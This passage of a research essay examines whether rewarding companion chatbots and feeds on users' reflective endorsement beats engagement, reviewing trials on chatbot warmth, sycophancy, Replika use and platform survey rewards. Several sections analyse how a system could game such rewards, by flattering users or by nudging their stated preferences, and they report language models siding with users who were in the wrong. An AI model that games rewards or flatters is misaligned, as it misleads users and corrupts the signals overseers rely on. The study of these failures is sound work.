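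Participants correctly predicted that cutting down for three weeks would reduce their later use. But those who knew the payment was coming hardly cut down beforehand, although doing so would have made it easier to earn. This is a point in favour of endorsement checks, because it suggests that asking people can draw out knowledge they neglect when they pick up their phones.

The habit that the economists measured and the sensitization that Robinson and Berridge describe also change differently during a break. The payment's effect shows that a habit weakens when people use an app less, and then partly returns. Sensitization persists, and its effects can be stronger after a month. If Ruth mostly has a habit, she would want the app less when she judged it after a few weeks away. If she is one of the few people who become sensitized to such things, the break would remove the habit but leave her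 response to the cue unchanged.

### What people can report about themselves

An endorsement check also depends on people knowing what they do and why. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The dose was too small to produce any feeling, and the users said both buttons were worthless. Many insisted they had pressed the two equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. If someone had asked these users whether they endorsed their choices, they would have answered about choices they had not made. A usage log would correct this kind of mistake, which is one reason to show Ruth hers.

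A log has its own problem, because people readily explain choices that someone attributes to them. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing details found only in the rejected face, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

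People have only a slight preference between two strangers' faces, whereas Ruth has spent 26 evenings with her chatbot. She would probably notice a log that credited her with someone else's month. But she might miss an error of a few hours, and she might defend the pattern she saw simply because it had her name on it. Writing "You chose to spend 52 hours with your companion" would encourage her to justify the choice. Her reasons would then be weak evidence of why she used the app, although her score might still be informative. To test for this, the developer could ask for a score before and after showing the log, and check whether users who give high scores also keep the app when leaving is easy.

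### How long a washout should be

The right length depends on what the developer wants to have faded before it asks the question.

| What has to fade | Time needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A craving set off by a cue | Possibly none, if the setting has no link with use | Flight attendants who smoke |
| The effect of having just used, or of being due to use | Hours for buprenorphine; unknown for chatbots | Badger and colleagues |
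| Withdrawal from a drug | Days to weeks | Robinson and Berridge |
| A habit of phone use | More than six weeks for all of it | *Digital Addiction* |
| Sensitization | Months or years, if it fades at all | Robinson and Berridge |

The evidence supports a benefit from distance, mostly from the first few hours. If a developer asks Ruth on Sunday afternoon, in a place where she doesn't use the app, her answer won't be swayed by her nine o'clock urge to use it or by the satisfaction of a conversation that has just ended. A break of two or three days might make her answer worse, because she would have missed several evenings without yet finding anything else to do, much like Badger's patients just before a dose. A break long enough for this effect to pass could take weeks, and one long enough for sensitization to fade would be impractical.

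Four weeks without the app could still be useful as an occasional audit. The developer would pay a random sample of users to stop, then compare their answers with those of a similar group that kept using it. Paying for the break matters because users who take a month off on their own probably differ from those who don't. If the two groups gave similar verdicts, as the Facebook users did, ordinary Sunday checks would be cheaper and about as good. If the verdicts differed widely, that would show that Sunday answers depended heavily on recent use. The developer could also ask some users in the evening, just before they opened the app, to see whether their judgment oscillates.

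A washout of any length may leave in place a false belief or a changed standard that the chatbot has given Ruth. The endorsement question can also bring back the want that the washout was meant to avoid, because Ruth has to think about the app to answer it. Robinson and Berridge hold that vivid imagery can trigger wanting as physical cues do. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* restates their theory and adds that urges triggered by imagery can persist for years after a person stops taking a drug. An endorsement check that arrived as a notification from the companion, with its picture and an excerpt from a favourite conversation, would be a very effective cue and might end Ruth's abstinence after a month away.

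This is hard to avoid entirely, because the details in the log that correct her memory also remind her of the evenings. A developer could reduce the effect by sending the question from a different address, as plain text without the companion's name or picture. It could ask for a score first, then show the hours as a short list of numbers and ask again. It could also measure the effect by sending half the users the plain version and half an illustrated one, then comparing their scores and how soon they next opened the app.

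## Experiments with feeds built on reflective preferences

Asking people at the right moment is useful only if a system based on their answers serves them better than one based on their clicks. Most experiments on this question use feeds, because researchers can re-order a feed without building a new product. They ask people what they would want on reflection, select or rank content to match, and compare the result with what an engagement-based feed would have shown.

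### Articles people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. For each article, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they actually wanted to read it and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers then trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42. The predictions were off by about 25 points on average, but they did better than recommending the same popular article to everyone.

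In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 posts and received one of the remaining ten as a recommendation. Depending on the group, it was the article one model predicted they would most want to read, the article another model predicted they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. They said whether they would choose it, and then everyone read it. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. For example, the ideal-preference model was more likely to pick personal finance tips, while the actual-preference model was more likely to pick a story about a paternity scandal.

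| Outcome (1 to 7 unless stated) | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

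All these differences were statistically significant. They show that engagement and reflective preference can favour different content, and that people shown what they would ideally read report feeling better off. However, the articles that attracted more readers also gave more pleasure, so this differs from the situation of Ruth, who still wants something she no longer likes.

Participants' reports of feeling better off are also weaker evidence of benefit than they may seem. Before reading, the ideal-preference group already expected to benefit more, by 0.69 points, and after reading the difference was 0.71. Reading barely changed the difference, which suggests that many people were judging the kind of article it was. Someone who believes that adults should read about personal finance will say that she would ideally read such an article and that it did her good, whether or not she learned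 anything. Khambatta and colleagues did not check whether anyone's finances improved.

### Tweets people say they want to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied people's own feeds in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, 806 American users of Twitter (now X) installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them and the ten latest from accounts they followed. The users then saw these roughly twenty tweets in random order and answered yes, no or indifferent when asked whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

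Twitter's engagement ranking matched these answers only 0.06 standard deviations better than chronological order did, and for political tweets it did 0.18 worse. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than without it.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers put together a third timeline from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. They also tried a variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility toward political opponents. An earlier version by Milli and colleagues (2023) gives the effects of all three timelines relative to chronological order, in standard deviations:

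| Outcome | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, less hostile tweets win ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Happiness felt by readers | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Partisanship of tweets | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Authors' hostility to their opponents | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.05 |

Ranking by stated preference removed most of the anger and hostility that engagement ranking had added. But this was almost entirely because users saw fewer tweets from their political opponents and less hostility toward their own side. Hostility toward the other side remained about as common as under engagement ranking. Users' feelings about the other side did not differ significantly between the two timelines.

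This side effect matters because the users' answers may have been sincere. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side deliberately as well as by reflex. An endorsement check can therefore produce a feed that users approve of but that is bad for public debate.

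Breaking ties by hostility avoided the narrowing without lowering approval. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average answer was 0.89 for the simple stated-preference timeline and 0.90 for the variant, against 0.53 under engagement ranking. Many tweets had the same score, so the tie-break could change which ones were shown without lowering the average. A commercial feed would probably break such ties by engagement, so if the question had only three possible answers, engagement could decide many rankings even if the reflective reward had a large weight.

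The twenty tweets were also a small pool, and the engagement ranking had chosen about half of them. Milli and colleagues point out that users might welcome civil tweets from the other side if there were more of them. The third timeline existed only in the analysis, so nobody used it.

A smaller study found no loss of opposing views. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 each arranged news posts into an ideal feed for one of three imaginary people: a liberal activist, an undecided voter or a young conservative. The researchers had selected participants who engaged with low-quality news in a mock feed but gave it little or no place in their ideal one. Their ideal feeds resembled an engagement ranking less than random orderings did. Participants put trustworthy sources first, and the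 political mix of their feeds was about as balanced as that of the engagement ranking.

The task may explain why this result differs from the Twitter result. Kim and colleagues deliberately included posts from both sides, and participants were choosing for someone else. People may recommend balanced news to others that they would not choose for themselves. A developer who asked Ruth what a person like her should see might therefore build a different feed from one who asked her what she wants to see.

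### Which behaviour comes closest to endorsement

Some engagement signals match people's considered values much better than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American X users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But the correlation between users' values and the values that X's algorithm promoted was −0.15.

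The researchers looked for an explanation in users' behavior. Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies had almost no correlation with values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to posts they object to. X's ranking formula has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the algorithm learns from these confrontations and shows users more posts that provoke them. They have not tested this causally, and the data on personal engagement came from only 149 participants.

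If they are right, a feed could move closer to its users' values by giving less weight to replies, without asking users anything. A companion chatbot can't do this as easily, because its main sign of engagement is that the user keeps replying.

Developers could also rank posts directly by a user's stated values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 participants compared two versions of their own Twitter feed, one ranked by a value important to them and one by engagement, and picked the one with more content reflecting that value. The study tested whether people can recognise the difference, but not whether they would be better off with the value-ranked feed.

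### Asking during use

Ruth's developer planned to ask her on Sunday, away from the app. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, argue for asking people while they are using a feed, because users forget settings pages, their preferences change, and a fast feed gives them little chance to notice that it no longer suits them.

Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. A user names something she wants to see more of or avoid, such as science facts or video games, and a language model turns this into a description of matching videos. When a match is unclear, Compass asks her. If she dislikes a gaming clip after watching several, it may suggest that she avoid gaming clips, and it occasionally summarises what she has been watching. It removes unwanted videos from the feed and inserts wanted ones. It also plays and likes suitable videos in a background tab so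 that YouTube's own algorithm recommends more of them.

In a ten-day trial, eight people used Compass and seven used a version in which they had to open a separate page to set or revise their preferences. Compass users revised their preferences 11.5 times on average. The other seven made one revision in total, and one of them forgot that the system existed. Videos that matched what users had said they wanted made up 49.3 per cent of the feed with Compass and 20.3 per cent without it. Compass users reported significantly more control over their feeds. They also rated their time as better spent, but that difference was not statistically significant in such a small group. The researchers had recruited the participants through personal connections.

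The trial is good evidence for prompting people to revise their preferences, but it does not show that asking during use is better than asking later. Nobody prompted the comparison group, whose members had to remember to revise their preferences on a settings page. A form sent to them on Sunday might have produced far more revisions.

Fresh answers have advantages. A user who has just watched a video can say exactly what was wrong with it, whereas by Sunday she may remember only that she watched too many. The question may also interrupt the habit, and Compass users described browsing more deliberately. But the user answers while she is still paying attention to the feed, when a want is most likely to affect her judgment, if it does at all.

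A simple calculation shows what this trade involves. Suppose any one answer misses Ruth's settled view by a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points on a 10-point scale. A single Sunday answer then has a mean squared error of 4. The average of twenty independent answers given during use has a mean squared error of

4/20 + b² = 0.2 + b²

where b is the shift that the pull of the app adds to every answer. Asking during use is more accurate if b is below about 1.95 points. If Ruth's judgment oscillates by 5 points between Sunday and nine in the evening, Sunday is much the better time.

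If a developer instead pools answers from 100 users who share Ruth's settled view to train one model for everyone, the error falls to 0.04 with one Sunday answer per user, and to 0.002 + b² with twenty answers per user during use. Asking during use is now more accurate only if b is below about 0.2 points, because averaging over many people reduces random error but not a shift that they all share. Frequent questions therefore suit a tool like Compass, which adjusts one person's feed, better than a company with thousands of answers. However, the calculation favors the Sunday answers because it assumes that memory does not distort them in a consistent direction.

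Asking during use and asking afterwards also suit different questions. Compass asks what a user wants to see, but she can want more science videos all evening and later wish she had slept instead. The total hours, which trouble Ruth most, are easier to judge afterwards. A developer could collect a user's content preferences during the week, then ask her on Sunday which ones she still holds. The share she drops would roughly measure how much her answers had depended on the moment.

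### No chance to learn manipulation

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what a reflective reward would do over months. Khambatta and colleagues measured reactions to one article in one sitting. Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets that people had already judged, and the interviews with young adults took about an hour. Compass users took part in at most five half-hour sessions.

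More importantly, no system learned from the answers that would be used to judge its success. Khambatta and colleagues trained their models once, on other people's ratings, and did not retrain them on whether readers felt better off. If they had done so repeatedly, the models might have learned to favour headlines that only sounded good for readers. In the Compass trial, YouTube's algorithm continued to learn from behaviour, some of it simulated, and had no direct access to users' reflections.

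The recommenders also had few ways to change what people thought on reflection. They could choose which article or video came next, but could not tell a user that evenings spent on the feed were good for her. A feed might still shift her standards through what it shows. Milli and colleagues found that tweets chosen by the engagement ranking made readers feel worse about their political opponents. If that feeling lasted, users might ask for fewer tweets from the other side, and a ranking built on their stated preferences would then show them fewer.

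So far, there is little evidence that feeds have such lasting effects. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Guess and colleagues in which changes to the ranking on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on users' hostility to the other party, even over three months. But the platforms had not trained those rankings to change attitudes, so the result shows only that feeds don't readily change them as a side effect.

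Compass comes closest to being able to influence its users' reflective answers, because it helps them decide what they prefer. Its users added 18 of their 80 preferences directly from the feed, where it makes its suggestions. Barua and colleagues did not train it to make suggestions that would raise its own score. If a developer rewarded it for the share of videos that match a user's preferences, it could learn to suggest preferences that the feed already satisfied. Someone who had watched forty cooking clips out of habit would get a prompt asking whether she wanted more cooking, and her "yes" would make the same feed look better aligned with her preferences.

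## Randomised trials of how AI use changes the people who would be asked

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can talk to its users about themselves every day. If those conversations change how Ruth sees her companion, they may also change how she judges her evenings with it, even if nobody has trained the chatbot to raise her score. Researchers can measure such changes by randomly assigning people to chatbots that behave differently and questioning them afterwards.

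### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 2,028 adults in the UK. The trial tested how people are affected by talking regularly to an AI that seeks a relationship with them. Such an AI jokes, expresses feelings and care for the user, claims experiences of its own, and gradually discloses more about itself.

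Kirk and colleagues controlled this behaviour with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers before it produces each word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add at one of the layers to push the replies in a particular direction. The team trained its vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship and the other avoided it. Adding the vector made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding ones more likely. A multiplier set the strength, from −1 (subtract the whole vector) through 0 (leave the model unchanged) to +1 (add the whole vector). The main analysis compares people whose chatbot had a positive multiplier, which made it warm, with people whose chatbot had a negative one, which made it cold.

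An instruction such as "be friendly" would have been simpler than steering, but users can override a model's instructions with their own requests. When simulated users asked the chatbot partway through a conversation to act like a close friend or more like a tool, models that relied on instructions changed by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model changed by less than 0.25 points, even at strengths beyond those used in the trial. Each participant therefore kept the type of chatbot they were randomly assigned.

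The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five multipliers. They also randomised whether participants discussed personal and emotional topics or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday and rated it each time, and on Fridays they answered questions about their attachment to it. Another 1,506 people talked to the same kinds of chatbot in a single session and answered follow-up questions after a month without it. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one group or the other.

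| Outcome (0 to 100) | Warm chatbots minus cold ones |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | 11 |
| Engaging, twentieth session | 4 |
| Helpful, average over the month | 0.22 (not significant) |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | 6.04 |
| Felt that the AI understood them | 10.34 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | 5.83 |
| Saw the AI as a friend more than a tool | 14.48 |
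| Believed that AI is conscious and has feelings | 4.93 |

### Less enjoyment and more attachment

The warm chatbots lost most of their advantage in engagingness because people came to find them slightly less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. If ratings had kept changing at the same rate, the gap would have closed in a little over two more weeks. A developer who compared the chatbots only on first conversations would therefore overestimate how much people continue to enjoy warmth.

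People liked the chatbot best, and became most attached to it, at a multiplier of about +0.5. The full vector made it warmer still, which put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 existing language models on the same behaviour, and the median model released in 2025 corresponded to a multiplier of +0.27. That is closer to the setting that produced the most attachment than to the coldest settings in the trial.

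Participants enjoyed the warm chatbots less over time but felt sadder at the end of each week's conversations. The researchers use this sadness to measure wanting, but the measure is imperfect because a person can be sad that a series of talks is over without feeling the cue-triggered pull that addiction researchers mean by wanting. The sadness also rose with the cold chatbots, though less steeply, and most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Because the researchers paid people to talk to the chatbot on a schedule, the trial could not measure how much anyone would have used it by choice.

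The study included one test of behaviour. At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and could either finish immediately or spend extra time saying goodbye for no extra pay. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, twice the odds for people who had talked to a chatbot only once. Those who said goodbye also reported much more sadness (65.6 against 35.9), which suggests that the sadness ratings were meaningful. But overall, people with warm chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones.

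Kirk and colleagues then looked at individuals and found that 23 per cent showed Ruth's pattern, in which liking falls while wanting rises. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one additional person developed this pattern, a figure epidemiologists call the number needed to harm. The number was 11 when warm chatbots with emotional topics were compared with cold chatbots with political ones.

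The 23 per cent figure may include people whose ratings barely moved, because the classification depends only on whether each person's liking and sadness rose or fell. The published odds ratio of 1.28 and number needed to harm of 23 together imply that about 25 per cent of people with warm chatbots showed the pattern, against 21 per cent with cold ones. Most of the people who showed it with warm chatbots would probably have shown it anyway. With emotional topics as well, the figures are about 27 and 18 per cent, a larger difference and the more relevant one for a companion app.

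The extra attachment did not measurably improve emotional health. People with warm chatbots felt slightly better immediately after talking than people with cold ones, by about 2.5 points, but this advantage shrank over the month. At the end of the month, they were no better off on standard scales of depression, anxiety, loneliness and wellbeing. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial could have detected an effect as small as the 0.09 that people gained from four weeks without Facebook. Participants who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A non-randomised comparison with the single-session group suggests that this was because talking about politics helped a little, while talking about feelings made no difference.

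### What stable helpfulness ratings would do to a reward

The helpfulness ratings are the trial's best evidence for the hypothesis that a cultivated want leaves considered judgment unaffected. People became more attached to the warm chatbots without coming to think them more useful, and this held throughout the month. They gave these ratings minutes after a conversation, so they did not need time away from the chatbots to separate attachment from usefulness.

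Perceived helpfulness and interest in having more conversations diverged even further when the conversations were emotional. Participants rated these conversations 4.34 points less helpful than the political ones on average, and the gap grew by about 0.28 points a session. Yet they ended the month 7.50 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. Helpfulness may mean something different in a policy debate than in a talk about loneliness, but participants' opinion of the conversations evidently did not rise to match their interest in having more.

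This would not be enough to protect Ruth. Suppose a developer used engagingness ratings for E in the reward formula, and helpfulness ratings for J. Using the averages over the month, the warm chatbot's advantage would be

5.44(1 − w) + 0.22w

which is positive at every weight. With w at 0.9, it is still about 0.7 points. The judgment is independent of the chatbot's appeal, but it does not count against the chatbot either, so the engagement score decides which version wins. Even if the true difference in helpfulness were at the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, −1.85, the cold chatbot would win only at weights above about 0.75. To correct for a cultivated want, J has to be lower for the system that cultivates it, and a question about helpfulness gives users no occasion to object to how much they use something.

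### From tool to friend

Changes in how people saw the AI support the rival hypothesis, that influence shifts from the want to the judgment. On average, people still regarded it as more of a tool than a friend, but warm chatbots moved them 14.48 points towards "friend". This could matter a great deal to an endorsement check, because many people who would regret spending twelve hours a week with a tool that does nothing useful would be glad to spend them with a friend. Ruth could look at an accurate log of her hours and approve of them because the chatbot has led her to see them as time with a friend.

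People's view of the AI as a tool or a friend changed during the first week, but not significantly afterwards. A developer who waited a month before asking Ruth would miss the change. To detect it, the developer would need her answers from before she started using the AI.

Beliefs about consciousness could affect Ruth's judgment too. The researchers measured these beliefs by combining five questions, which covered whether AI assistants are conscious, have emotions and feel upset when insulted. If Ruth thinks her chatbot minds being left alone, using it less may seem unkind. Feedback after the event corrected false claims about products in the shopping experiments, but it would not help much here because nothing in her log can show her whether the chatbot has feelings.

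The increase in people's intention to seek AI companionship comes closest to a measured change in preference, because the researchers asked about that intention before and after the month. Such a change could be as welcome as Ruth's change of heart about the choir. This reading is less persuasive because wellbeing did not improve, though four weeks of short conversations may be too little to improve it.

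These comparisons are also with cold chatbots rather than with no AI use, so part of each difference could come from cold chatbots putting people off. The single-session group might have helped to settle this, since a single conversation with a warm chatbot had no significant effect on companionship intentions or beliefs about consciousness a month later. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs about AI in general change only with repeated conversations. But they questioned the repeated-use group on the last day of the trial and the single-session group after a month without the chatbot, so a single conversation may have had an effect that faded. For the same reason, the trial cannot show whether the changes produced by a month of use would survive a washout, which is what Ruth's developer most needs to know.

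Kirk and colleagues do not report asking participants whether they endorsed their use of the AI. At the end, participants said whether they expected to miss it and wrote a short reflection on the experience, and 93 per cent agreed that they had enjoyed the study, but none of these measures endorsement. The researchers also set the schedule, so participants had little pattern of use of their own to endorse. The trial therefore does not test the proposal directly. It shows that an AI's manner can change beliefs and preferences on which an endorsement would plausibly depend, but not whether the endorsement would change with them.

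A similar trial could answer that with a few more questions. Before the original trial began, participants described their ideal AI assistant on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend. Asking again at the end would show whether their standards had moved towards the chatbot they were assigned. The researchers could also let people use the chatbot as much as they liked and ask them, at the end and a month later, whether they approved of how they had used it. With about 800 people in each of the warm and cold groups, and a standard deviation of 25 points in their answers, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.5 points. Suppose the warm chatbots led to longer use without making people better off. If cultivating the want leaves people's judgment of it unchanged, those with warm chatbots should approve of their use less than those with cold ones. If they approved of it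 more, the warm chatbots would probably have changed their judgment as well as the want.

### Flattery and the sense of being right

Besides making the model warmer, the steering vector made it more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with users or flatter them. The model's score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 37 per cent at a multiplier of −1.5 to 89 per cent at +1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of multipliers. Some of the effects that Kirk and colleagues attribute to relationship-seeking may therefore be effects of sycophancy.

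Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, isolated flattery by having people consult an AI about quarrels. They first checked how common flattery was in eleven language models. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, choosing posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

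In one experiment, 804 people read about a quarrel of this kind, imagined themselves as the writer, and then read an AI reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or the opposite.

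On a scale from 1 to 7, people who talked to the flattering chatbot about their own conflicts rated themselves about 1 point more in the right than people who talked to the critical one, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. In the imagined quarrels, the differences were about 2 points and 1.5 points. Yet in both experiments people rated the flattering replies about 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted the AI more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) have since published the work in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They report that even one conversation reduced people's willingness to take responsibility.

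This is closer to an endorsement check than anything in the steering trial, because it concerns how people judge their own behaviour. One of the three statements measuring willingness to repair was that the participant should change certain things about herself. Ruth's Sunday wish to use the app less is the same kind of judgment. If a chatbot can make a person less critical of how she treated a friend just by taking her side, it can plausibly make her less critical of how she spends her evenings.

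The experiments are weaker evidence that flattery made people wrongly confident. The comparison group's chatbot was instructed to find fault, so the difference between the groups could come from flattery raising people's confidence, criticism lowering it, or both. The experiments had no third group that went without advice. In the imagined quarrels, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think the flattered participants were mistaken. In the live conversations, the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts and heard only one side of each, so some participants may have been right.

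Cheng and colleagues also took their measurements immediately afterwards, before anyone could act on the advice and regret it, or hear from the other person. A week later, Ruth's sister might tell her side of the story and undo the effect. Few people could do the same for Ruth's view of her evenings, which she spends alone with the chatbot.

People could not easily tell that they had been flattered. Those who had talked to the flattering chatbot called it objective, fair or honest about as often as those who had talked to the critical one did. Asking Ruth whether her companion gives her unbiased advice would therefore reveal little, though telling her how it had been set up might reveal more. The researchers told participants in the live experiment whether their chatbot was built to agree or disagree, but only after they had answered the questions. Asking the same questions again at that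 point would have been an easy way to test whether people revise a judgment when they learn how they came to it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, and leave this to future work.

The two sets of results seem to conflict, because flattery raised people's ratings of quality while a warm manner left their ratings of helpfulness unchanged. The comparison groups may explain the difference, since a chatbot that condemns the user is likely to get worse ratings than one that is merely formal. What the flattery is about may also matter. In the imagined quarrels, taking people's side changed how far they thought themselves in the right, but rewriting the replies in the tone of a close friend did not. A user's judgment might therefore be unaffected by a friendly manner but still be swayed by a chatbot that agrees with her on the question she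 has to judge, which in an endorsement check is whether her use is good for her.

### What people do when the payments stop

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a group with no chatbot, which the steering trial lacked. The researchers randomly assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Of these, 155 completed the study.

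In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, talking to Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. After one and two weeks, people who talked to the chatbot reported a stronger desire for company than people who played word games (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a 5-point scale), but the difference was no longer significant by the end. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people. However, participants were asked only whether they wanted someone to talk to, support or company at that moment, so some may have had Replika in mind.

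Four weeks after the payments ended, the researchers asked 130 of the participants whether they had carried on. In the chatbot group, 22 per cent had used Replika again, while 62 per cent of the others had gone on playing word games. Only 6 of 65 people were still using Replika. For most people, then, three weeks with a companion chatbot did not create a lasting want. This finding still relies on participants' own reports, but it is a useful corrective to the results on intentions because it concerns what people did when nobody was paying them.

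It does not rule out that a few people developed one. If a warm chatbot causes Ruth's pattern in one person in 11 or one in 23, a group of 65 would include about three to six of them, and a comparison of averages would probably miss them. Wordle is also a demanding standard, because many people play its daily puzzle for years without anyone worrying about them. Continued use alone cannot show which want is more harmful.

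Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants how harmful or helpful Replika had been to their social interactions and to their relationships with family and friends. This is the closest thing to an endorsement check in these trials, because participants judged how their own use had affected their lives. Those who saw the chatbot as more human tended to rate its effects more positively, with a correlation of 0.71 by day 21. But they did not score significantly higher on a separate 18-item scale of social health.

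Together with the steering trial, this suggests one way a chatbot could win approval without serving anyone better. Warm behaviour made an AI seem more conscious in that trial, by 11 points, and people who see a chatbot as more human judge its effects on them more favourably. If seeming more human causes the better ratings, a system trained on endorsement scores could raise them by acting more like a person. But the evidence for that link is only a correlation, whereas the effect of warmth was measured in a randomised comparison. People who found Replika helpful may have come to see it as more human for that reason, or some people may give high marks to everything. Ratings of word games showed a weaker correlation of the same kind after a week (0.35), which was no longer significant later.

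People who seek out a companion app may respond differently from volunteers paid to try one. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference between the more psychologically vulnerable participants in their chatbot group and the rest in how much they felt the chatbot had affected their social lives. But only 31 participants were in the more vulnerable group, and they had not chosen to use the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues also recruited from the general population, and they warn that more vulnerable users may be harmed in ways their trial could not detect.

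Observational studies give some support to that warning. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for a year. It found that lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship and that doing so might make them lonelier over time. *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (ICT Health, 2026) describes Stanford research on Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, with a similar finding for people who have few social contacts. Such studies cover longer use and more typical users than the trials do, but they are less able than randomised trials to separate a chatbot's effects from those of the circumstances that led someone to use it. If Ruth was already losing touch with her friends when she installed the app,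 we could not tell whether the app or the loss of contact had caused her loneliness six months later.

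## Platforms and AI developers that have trained on users' stated judgments

Large video and social media platforms have trained on their users' stated judgments for years, with far more people than the academic feed experiments reached. Most of their surveys ask about a single video or post, so they are simpler than an endorsement check. They still show how platforms turn survey answers into a reward, and how much of the user's judgment can be lost in the process.

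### From a few answers to a reward for everyone

In 2021, YouTube explained that it asks some viewers to give a video they have watched one to five stars. It counts the time they spent on the video as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most people never answer, so the company used the ratings it received to train a model that predicts everyone else's. Two people who worked on YouTube's recommendations said in a report carried by Arab News that the aim was to prevent the bad feeling that can follow hours of uninspired viewing.

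In 2019, Facebook began asking people whether a post was worth their time. In *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019), it announced that it would show them links it predicted they would find worthwhile. It also used surveys to decide how much each kind of engagement should count. A user might be more likely to like a friend's running video than an article, but more likely to share the article. Facebook (2021) gave more weight to its predictions of the actions people had called more meaningful.

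Google researchers have described in detail how to train on users' survey answers. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) updates their 2021 workshop paper, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*. REINFORCE is a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely the more reward follows it. On the large commercial platform the researchers studied, about 2 per cent of people answered the surveys, and only one in thousands of engagement signals came with an answer.

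Their network has two parts that share one internal description of the user. One part chooses items to recommend. The other predicts the probability that the user would give an item four or five stars, and it can read the shared description but not alter it. In training, the researchers multiply the engagement reward by this probability, and they set the reward to zero if the probability is not above 0.75:

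R = E × J if J > 0.75, and otherwise R = 0

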